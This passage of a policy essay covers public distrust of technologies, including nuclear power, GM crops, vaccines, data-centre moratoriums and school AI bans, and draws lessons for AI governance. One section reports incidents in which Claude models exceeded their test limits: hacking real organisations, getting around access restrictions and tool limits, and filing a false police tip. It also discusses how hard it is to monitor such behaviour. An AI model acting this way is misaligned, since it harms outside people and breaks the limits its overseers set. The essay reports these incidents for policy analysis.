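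This may be partly because the moratoriums are new. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so if a county refused a permit in June 2026, any shortage might not appear until 2028. The effect would also be hard to trace, because researchers who rent computers over the internet might notice higher prices but could not easily link them to a particular town.

How much a moratorium could hurt safety research depends on whose computers the researchers use. University groups often study smaller models that anyone can download, and they can do a lot of this work on a few chips or a few hundred. Larger university projects use shared machines such as Empire AI's. In Ypsilanti, the academic part of the centre might get a tenth of the power, or 5 to 10 megawatts. If a university built only this part, the centre would fall below New York's threshold, so it would not need the exemption.

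Government institutes have other options. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that needs only about 5 megawatts and that American moratoriums don't affect. Independent evaluators such as METR usually test a company's model over the internet, while it runs on computers the company owns or rents. They depend more on the company's permission than on having their own data centre, and a moratorium would affect them mainly if the company ran short of computers and cut back on outside testing.

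Safety teams inside AI companies are probably the most exposed to moratoriums, because they compete with other teams for the same computers. But they can run short of computing power without any moratorium. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Few towns had moratoriums then, and OpenAI's managers could have given the team a larger share of the company's computers.

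The New York figures suggest that any effect so far is small. If the delayed gigawatt would all have opened in 2027, nobody builds it elsewhere, and every user in the country loses the same share, a safety team would lose 2% of its new capacity that year. It would lose less than 2% of its total capacity, because existing data centres would keep running. The loss could be larger if companies chose to protect their products and take the whole shortage from safety work.

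Future moratoriums could do more damage if they set a low threshold and leave out a research exemption. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) compared bills in several states and found thresholds from 1 to 100 megawatts. The table converts these thresholds into numbers of AI chips, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. Actual power use varies a good deal between chips.

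| Threshold | Where | Chips in a centre of that size |
|---:|---|---:|
| 100 MW | Bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin | 50,000 |
| 50 MW | New York's order and a bill in South Dakota | 25,000 |
| 20 MW | The New York legislature's bill | 10,000 |
| 5 MW | Bill in South Carolina | 2,500 |
| 1 MW | Bill in Virginia | 500 |

Few universities could afford 25,000 chips, so New York's order would rarely affect a dedicated safety laboratory even without an exemption. But a limit of 1 megawatt could stop an ordinary university cluster. The Ypsilanti utility's moratorium on new water and sewer connections covers "AI computing facilities" as well as data centres, and even a small laboratory that tests AI models might count as such a facility.

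If moratoriums became strict enough to create a national shortage of computers, safety researchers would have fewer chips, but AI companies would also take longer to train more capable models. The effect on researchers would depend on whether they lack computers or time. A team that needs thousands of chips to study a large model might lose months of work, while one struggling to test each new model before its release might welcome the delay.

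## What the cases share, where they differ, and when distrust was right

Distrust played some part in all seven cases, but its importance varied widely, as did the losses. Most of the wide ranges in the table come from disagreement about what would have happened otherwise.

| Case | What opponents blocked | How | Best estimate of the loss | Evidence that distrust was the cause | Recovered by December 2026? |
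|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | New reactors, and working ones in Germany and Japan | Tighter rules, closure laws, refused restarts | €3 billion to €8 billion a year for Germany's 2011 closures; a very uncertain 318 million life years worldwide | Strong for Germany, weak for the worldwide slowdown | Some governments have changed course, but Germany's reactors are closed for good |
| Nuclear waste | Test drilling and underground laboratories | Refused sites and permits | Decades of delay, with no credible death toll | Fairly strong, except where the rock was poor | In Finland and Sweden, but not in Britain or the United States |
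| GM crops | Field trials, Golden Rice, Bt eggplant | Sabotage, stalled approvals, a court order | Bt eggplant yields about 50% higher in Bangladesh; from zero to 1.4 million life years for Golden Rice | Strong for the ruined trials, weak for Golden Rice's early delays | Partly in Europe, not in the Philippines |
| Solar geoengineering | Small outdoor experiments | Partners pulled out, a city refused | Missing measurements that nobody has valued | Strong for the Swedish balloon flight, mixed for SPICE | A British programme plans similar tests |
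| LYMErix | The only Lyme vaccine for people | Falling demand, lawsuits | 91 to 4,560 cases a year | Moderate, alongside a weak recommendation | A successor is under review |
| Driverless taxis | Service in New York and Massachusetts | Governors dropped plans to change the law | 16 to 190 injury crashes for a one-year delay in Boston | Weak, because many opponents were protecting jobs | No |
| Data centres | Some commercial projects | Local moratoriums, a state permit pause | About 2% of a year's new American capacity; no known loss of safety research | Moderate, alongside bills, water and noise | Too early to tell |

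### New projects are easier to stop than old ones

Most of the blocked projects were new, and the older options that stayed in use were often more dangerous. Utilities ran ageing reactors and coal plants, Britain kept its nuclear waste in surface stores, and people in Boston still ride with human drivers.

Permits may explain this more than psychology does. A new project needs permission, so its opponents can speak at a hearing, blame a particular developer and protest at a particular site. A coal plant that opened in 1975 already has its permits, and the people it harms are spread across several counties and mostly don't know it is harming them. Opponents therefore have more power over new projects, even when they distrust the old ones just as much. Germany's reactors and LYMErix are exceptions, because they were already in use when people turned against them.

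The cases with the largest losses rarely have the clearest evidence that distrust caused them. Opposition plainly stopped the Swedish balloon flight and ruined the field trials, but the loss was mostly data whose value nobody can estimate. The largest loss figures, for reactors worldwide and Golden Rice, have the weakest evidence that distrust was responsible. Germany's closures are the main exception to this pattern. A claim that distrust kills large numbers of people may therefore combine the death toll from one case with the proof of cause from another.

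Where recovery has come at all, it has often taken decades, as it did for Sweden's nuclear waste repository.

In all seven cases, somebody had already complained of a loss. When distrust stops something dangerous, usually nothing notable happens, and few people study it. The table therefore can't show how often distrust is mistaken.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. Their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). For an earlier volume, the editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

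Hansen and Tickner searched books, papers and websites and interviewed experts, including some from industry. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national ones, then on their own reading of the journals.

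Only four of the 88 cases passed:

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would add another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
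| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, swine flu and a maize disease. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected the maize disease to return. In both cases officials overreacted to a natural threat, so only the saccharin and food irradiation cases resemble the blocking of a technology.

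In the nitrites case, alarm led to something better than a ban. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which keep cured meat free of the bacterium that causes botulism, can turn into chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators left nitrites on the market but lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals. Average nitrite residues eventually fell by four-fifths, and the meat stayed just as safe from botulism.

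### What the count leaves out

The review counts only government regulation, so LYMErix could not qualify as a false alarm, however safe it was. The MMR scare doesn't qualify either, because no regulator withdrew that vaccine. But many British parents refused it, and in 2012 and 2013 doctors around Swansea reported more than 1,000 cases of measles, largely among young people who had missed the injection. The review's method therefore misses much of the harm that distrust can do.

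Hansen and Tickner's treatment of nuclear power is also debatable. They reasonably point out that American reactor orders fell before Three Mile Island, mostly for economic reasons. But they also cite reactors' waste and expensive electricity as reasons not to call nuclear power a false alarm, without weighing these against the harm from coal. If they had, they might have listed nuclear power with nitrites, as a choice between two risks.

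In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) attacked an earlier version of the study. He thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea, but argued that the criteria were so loose that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst about a chemical as a precaution, and Cox accused the researchers of treating such assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance was less careful in an opinion piece on Cambridge Network. It fairly objected that "high confidence" was a subjective judgement, but wrongly complained that the review listed the MMR vaccine as unsettled.

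Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. The share of false alarms depends heavily on the sorting. The four false alarms are 5% of all 88 cases, but 13% of the settled cases, which also include 28 real risks. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms as if all of them were false raises the share to 35% (15 out of 43). That is too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The evidence on some unsettled cases has also changed since 2013. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

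Even a perfect sorting of the 88 cases would not show how often alarms in general are false, because most of the cases came from a few authors who were looking for false alarms. The review is better evidence of those authors' own errors, since nearly a third of the alarms they dismissed were about real dangers, including acid rain, asbestos in schools and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

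The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971, taken from a list that another researcher had compiled without trying to prove either point. According to a review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. The amount of press hype made no difference to whether a warning was right, but warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. The source of a warning is only a rough guide, since the theory that LYMErix might cause arthritis came from respected scientists and now looks mostly wrong.

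### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women abroad were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the FDA, did not trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more, according to Global Health NOW. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that she and a few colleagues held out for more than a year while the drug was on sale in over 20 countries. Merrell withdrew its application after doctors abroad found that thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

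WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. The American cases occurred partly because Merrell had already given doctors more than two million tablets for what it called trials.

How much harm Kelsey prevented depends on a counterfactual, just as the losses from distrust do. West Germany had about 56 million people in 1960 and the United States about 180 million. If Americans had taken the drug as often as Germans did,

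2,500 × 180 ÷ 56 = about 8,000 babies

But Germans could buy thalidomide for about four years, and Americans would have had it for only about one before the news came out, which reduces the 8,000 to about 2,000. The true number could be higher because sales of a new drug tend to grow, or lower because Americans would have needed a prescription. The case for Kelsey's caution is strong at any of these figures, since it only meant that Americans went without one more sedative.

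Thalidomide is weaker evidence in favour of *public* distrust, because most Americans had never heard of the drug while Kelsey was reviewing it. She had the training to see gaps in the data and the legal power to refuse approval until the company filled them. A company with a safe drug could have satisfied her by supplying the data, but that would not satisfy protesters who reject a technology whatever the tests find.

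Caution of this kind also harms people, but they are harder to identify. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, largely because of thalidomide. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists doubted that the law caused the whole fall, because new drugs were becoming rarer in Britain too.

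### School bans on AI

Distrust can also block something whose benefit nobody has established. On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. New York City banned it for a year for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14 (Associated Press, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, ABC News, 2026). The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the district's total (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, 2026). Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using it on the district's devices, also for a year (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

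Parents complained that schools were experimenting on children with unproven technology (Josephine Walker, 2026, *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*). They had some reason to doubt the districts' judgement. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, and it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). New York proposed rules in March 2026 that left most decisions to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

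The parents were also right that the technology was unproven. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Seth Walker, Lily Fesler and colleagues, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52, or 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and many of the others were not designed to measure it. After screening the newest 868 papers, the researchers kept 32. Five of those tested AI tools on students in American schools, where the previous edition had found no such study. Most of the new studies took place in universities.

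Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help students when it explained new material than when it did their work for them, but neither use consistently improved learning. One study used an online maths platform where some problems were text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others were graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. In another study, American college students who had AI draft their essays produced better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without AI. A few studies found gains from AI tutoring that lasted up to a week, but nobody has shown that the gains last longer.

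Supporters of AI in schools can cite many more favourable summaries, but these may be weak evidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier results on AI in education. All were positive, but the auditors found serious flaws in the research.

This evidence doesn't show whether a year without AI in class will leave these students better or worse off, so the bans can't yet be counted as a collateral loss. They could still delay finding out, because testing a tool requires comparing students who use it with similar students who don't. New York is allowing supervised pilots in some high schools, but a coalition that wants a complete moratorium objects to them and says the city has no measures for judging the tools.

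The bans may also repeat the pattern in the table. Los Angeles can control its own devices but not a student's phone. A student there can still have a chatbot write an essay at home, which is the use most likely to harm learning, but can't use an AI tutor on a school computer with a teacher in the room.

### Why people kept flying

Flying has some of the features that Slovic found alarm people most, since passengers have no control and one mistake can kill hundreds of them. Yet passenger numbers have grown through decades of fatal crashes. Arnold Barnett, who studies airline safety at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

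Many people credit the way the industry investigates accidents. Under an international standard that dates from 1951, investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders, publish their findings and recommend changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976.

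An early success came after two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954. The British government grounded all Comets, and its scientists put the cabin of one in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. The Comet's maker never regained its lead, but other manufacturers used the findings, and passengers were soon filling their jets.

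Independent investigation can't be the whole explanation. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads in a typical year, and no independent body investigates most of the crashes, yet almost everyone still drives. Nuclear power had thorough public inquiries after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they did little to restore trust, and the Japanese inquiry gave people more reasons to distrust the industry.

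Drivers and airline passengers choose the risk and get an obvious benefit from it, while people who live near a reactor may have no choice and get little benefit. People who live near an airport are in a similar position when it plans to expand, and they often resist. The British government backed a third runway at Heathrow in 2003, and opposition over noise and pollution has helped to delay it ever since. People also give up a form of flying when they have something better. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people in 1937 and, even though American and German officials investigated it, ended passenger airship travel, because aeroplanes were about to make the same journeys faster.

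Investigation probably matters more over decades, because it helps to make flying safer. Airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year. At the death rate of 1968 to 1977, that would mean

5 billion ÷ 350,000 = about 14,000 deaths a year

or a crash that killed 150 people every four days. Familiarity would probably not have kept people flying through that. Better engines, radar and training deserve much of the credit for the improvement, but some changes came directly from accidents. After an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, regulators required large passenger jets to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

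In a more recent case, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the American regulator about the software involved. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. When it returned, most passengers flew on it with little objection. They may have trusted the investigators and the repairs, but many people never check what kind of aircraft they have booked. While the MAX was grounded, airlines kept flying older 737s, which in this case were safer than the new model.

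## What AI policy can borrow from these cases

AI policymakers can consider five remedies from other technologies: exemptions for research, independent inspection, prompt disclosure of accidents, local consent with payment, and national laws that override local refusals. A remedy can improve safety or public trust without improving the other, so policymakers need separate evidence of its effect on each.

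### The 2014 pause on virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the decision to a series of accidents at government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax they thought was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild bird flu with a deadly one. None of the accidents involved the kind of experiment the government paused, but they revived an older dispute about scientists who had made bird flu spread between ferrets.

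According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the pause covered work that might make one of these viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, "in mammals", which included mice. People were still catching MERS at the time, and researchers were trying to adapt the virus to sicken mice because they had no small animal on which to test vaccines and drugs. The virologist Kanta Subbarao told a government advisory board, "This moratorium will stop that research" (KBIA, 2014).

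The rule allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Two months later, officials exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Even Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, supported restarting the coronavirus work, because nobody was trying to make those viruses spread more easily between people.

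The advisory board's minutes, NSABB (2014), put the number of projects affected by the pause at about 18. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* later put it at 21, of which 10 received exceptions. Officials therefore let almost half of the work they had stopped continue. The exceptions kept the delay to the MERS studies short, though a more careful definition of the work to be paused could have avoided it. Officials had expected their review to take about a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017.

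### An exemption that companies can't stretch

New York's data centre order already exempts research, but an AI company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions can make it less likely to do harm, but it also makes the model easier to sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to build ChatGPT.

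The virus rules suggest a way to limit such relabelling. Epstein finds that American policies since 2013 share three parts: a description of the experiments that need extra review, conditions each experiment must meet, and a reviewer above the agency that wants to fund the work. The 2013 conditions required that the question matter to public health, that no safer method could answer it, and that scientists expect to share the results widely.

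A pause on AI development could work in a similar way. It would still allow tests of existing models, just as NIH mostly allowed tests of natural viruses. A company that wanted to train a new model for safety research would have to name the danger it was studying and explain why an existing or smaller model would not be enough. A reviewer with no stake in the company would decide whether to allow the training. The rule could also forbid the company from selling the new model or using it in products without a separate permit. That would remove much of the reason to mislabel commercial work as safety research, although the company could still use any methods it had learned.

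These rules would be harder to enforce for AI than for viruses. NIH paid for the research it paused, so it could read about two dozen proposals and withhold the money. The policies Epstein reviewed never covered privately funded research, and private companies do most of the work on advanced AI. The MERS exemption was also unusually easy to justify, because adapting the virus to mice was unlikely to make it more dangerous to people. AI safety researchers, by contrast, often need to study the powerful models that people fear.

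### Inspectors from inside the nuclear industry

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to inspect their nuclear plants. Its staff visit each plant with engineers borrowed from other utilities, compare the plant with standards that are often stricter than the law, and give it a numerical rating.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains what happens if a utility ignores the findings. INPO's chief executive takes the matter up with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it hard for the utility to get insurance, but by 2007 INPO had never needed to. INPO and its members keep the inspection reports from the public, though the industry's own insurer can read them.

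In the early 1980s, the typical American nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, most had none, and workers' accident rate and total radiation dose had both fallen by a factor of seven. INPO attributes these gains to the industry's efforts and its own support. But its effect is hard to isolate, because every American nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government had also tightened its rules. For more recent improvements, NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the government regulator and the utilities' safety culture as well as INPO.

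Peer pressure seems to work better with a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry, and the top executives soon left. Inspectors can also miss serious dangers. In 2002, after two decades of INPO visits, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

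METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside evaluators usually test AI models on terms the companies have agreed to. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. President Trump called them "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Nuclear utilities police themselves too, but a utility that refused to do so could lose its insurance, and the government could still close its plants.

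Utilities also had better reasons to watch one another than AI companies do. Most of them did not compete for customers in INPO's early years, and they expected another accident anywhere to hurt them all. AI companies compete directly, so one may gain from another's scandal. California, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless taxis but let Waymo keep expanding. AI is also harder to inspect, because researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model is safe, whereas engineers broadly agree on what a well-run reactor looks like.

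Testing can cause harm, as it did when experimental GM rice got into the American food supply. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had turned off some of the model's safeguards and given it live internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides live internet access as standard in these tests. It also published its own report on the incident in August, and people have more reason to believe an inspector that reports its own accidents.

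### A false tip to the police

Anthropic has also reported accidents in its own tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

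Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it submitted a false tip through a form for unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area. Its instructions told it not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. The dates come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

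| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so even a duty to report immediately would have saved only nine days. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it, but it defines these incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a spam folder would probably not count. To shorten the 72 days before discovery, a regulator would have to require companies to monitor their tests more closely.

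Large-scale monitoring of AI models is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 test records, which found three cases where Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August after assembling more records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing records for outsiders exposed a gap in the company's own search, and an outside check would still be useful because Claude did much of the final review of its own behaviour.

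Disclosing problems may help a company's reputation. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered an organisation more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when someone else revealed it first. But Slovic's asymmetry principle suggests that frequent reports of problems will still reduce trust. A company that searches carefully for problems will also have more to report than one that barely looks, so voluntary disclosure can put the more careful company at a disadvantage.

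Compulsory reporting would reduce that disadvantage. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* proposes a central government system for reporting AI incidents. Aviation offers a model, but American crash investigators' reports can't be used in damages suits, and AI companies have no similar protection. ABC News reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over a test in which its AI agents allegedly entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Legal protection might encourage companies to report more, but it could make it harder for people they had harmed to win compensation.

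*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent further false tips, but it could make the tests less realistic, since customers will use the models on real websites. Anthropic took this precaution after its own mistakes, so it is not a collateral loss from public distrust, though a permanent ban on live testing by every company and evaluator could become one.

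### Consent, payment and compensation

Finland gave towns that might host nuclear waste a veto. Towns could have the same right over large data centres, with enough information and time to negotiate before deciding. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a town specific benefits. It also calls for binding rules to protect other customers' electricity bills, because companies' pledges to cover their costs are voluntary. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on this issue, has advanced in the House of Representatives.

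Residents need reliable figures to judge an offer, but Brookings notes that estimates of data centres' effects vary widely because analysts can't see the companies' data. Offering money may also backfire, as it did in the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen. It is more likely to work when the money covers a cost that people already expect, such as a higher electricity bill.

A town can consent to a data centre only for itself, even when the effects reach people elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, but still affected the same people's air and water. The effects of the AI models spread much further, and a county that accepts a data centre has not consented for a translator in another country who loses work to a model running in it.

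Compensation after an accident could reach some of those people. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions proposals to base liability for AI catastrophes on nuclear law. Since 1957, American law has required reactor owners to have insurance or other financial cover, and has capped their liability. After Three Mile Island, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. Insurers paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs.

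The nuclear and vaccine compensation schemes would be harder to copy for AI. A reactor accident has a known place and date, but someone who loses money to an AI-written fraud may not know which model wrote it. Insurers have little data on AI accidents for setting prices. The vaccine compensation programme depends on an official table of recognised injuries, and no such list exists for AI. A cap on liability could also weaken a company's reasons to be careful, because someone else would bear the cost of the worst accidents.

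### Overriding states and towns

A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a limit that they may not. The AI Now Institute wants a minimum standard, and recommends a clause that lets states and towns pass stricter rules on data centres. Many AI companies would prefer a limit, so that they can follow one set of rules instead of a different set in each state.

In 2025 Congress considered a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators through figures on the right such as Steve Bannon. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and telling officials to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. The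 draft was to leave in place state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centres.

No experiment has tested whether overriding people deepens their distrust, and the historical cases point in different directions. Congress overrode Nevada's veto of the Yucca Mountain repository, and the state fought the project until it collapsed. California overruled San Francisco on driverless taxis, and Waymo built a safety record that it might never have had if the city had decided. The taxis still operate, and the city still complains that they block streets. A 1996 federal law stopped local governments from refusing mobile phone masts over radiation fears if the masts met federal limits. Companies built the networks, though some people still have those fears.

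Phones and taxis gave local people something many of them wanted, while the Nevada repository offered them little. Credible national rules may also matter. In the United States, the federal government alone certifies that airliners are safe, and few people demand a state certificate as well. If the federal government overrode state AI laws without putting strong rules in their place, people would have to trust companies that had less supervision than before. The change would also take away the kind of local power that raised trust most in Slovic's survey.

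If the federal government overrides a state's opposition to a technology, opponents may just give different reasons. Federal law leaves reactor safety to the federal government, but California banned new reactors in 1976 until the country had an approved way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. If Congress stopped states from regulating the safety of AI, a state could still try to block data centres over electricity prices.

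### Whether to encourage public anger

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to organise the public. Leicht thinks building a mass AI safety movement would do more harm than good. He argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. People angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies could take over the movement. Politicians might also dismiss genuine public concern if they learned that donors had organised the protests. He prefers small groups with narrow causes, such as artists campaigning on copyright.

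Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that quiet lobbying by well-connected experts is not working, and that the movement needs ordinary people, including those who care more about their jobs than about extinction. It reports that one pro-AI political network claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organised groups will shape the law.

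Others go further and see public pressure as the only effective way to restrain AI companies. In their view, public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, so even a confused movement would lead to more caution. A company that expects hostile councils, prosecutors and voters has a reason to avoid scandals, whatever the protesters' exact demands.

Earlier technologies provide some evidence for each side. Fossil fuel companies and mining unions used the alarm over Chernobyl for their own purposes, which is the sort of capture Leicht fears. But public opposition to GM crops also helped bring about the British farm trials, which found harm to wildlife. Regulators can also stop a harmful product without public pressure, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. But she had the legal power to refuse a drug, and Congress may not create a similar power over AI unless voters demand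 it.

Anger can also turn violent. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism have produced less violence than one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

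### A national halt on data centres

The same disagreement affects data centre policy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants a temporary national moratorium on approving and building data centres to give states and towns time to write rules. It argues that only the federal government can stop developers from moving to another district when one rejects them. More than 200 environmental groups have also called for a national halt.

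Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would impose such a halt. According to Brookings, it would apply to centres above 20 megawatts that use high-performance equipment or liquid cooling, and to facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. It would last until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation".

Brookings argues that moratoriums may calm residents for a while but will not slow projects already under way, and that a broadly worded ban could threaten the digital economy. It recommends that lawmakers focus on transparency and safeguards instead. But it acknowledges that a pause can help if officials use the time to collect data, hold public meetings and negotiate with developers.

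AI Now has the better argument about developers who move to a neighboring jurisdiction, since a local ban can't stop them. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's proposed bill is weaker on how its halt would end. The 2014 virus pause lasted about three times as long as planned, even though officials could finish the review themselves. Ending the AI halt would depend on a divided Congress agreeing on AI. A fixed end date, which Congress could vote to extend, would reduce the risk that the halt accidentally becomes permanent. The bill would also need a clear exemption for safety research, because a rule that covers AI development "at scale" could stop a shared university computer.

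### The argument that safety work makes AI companies respectable

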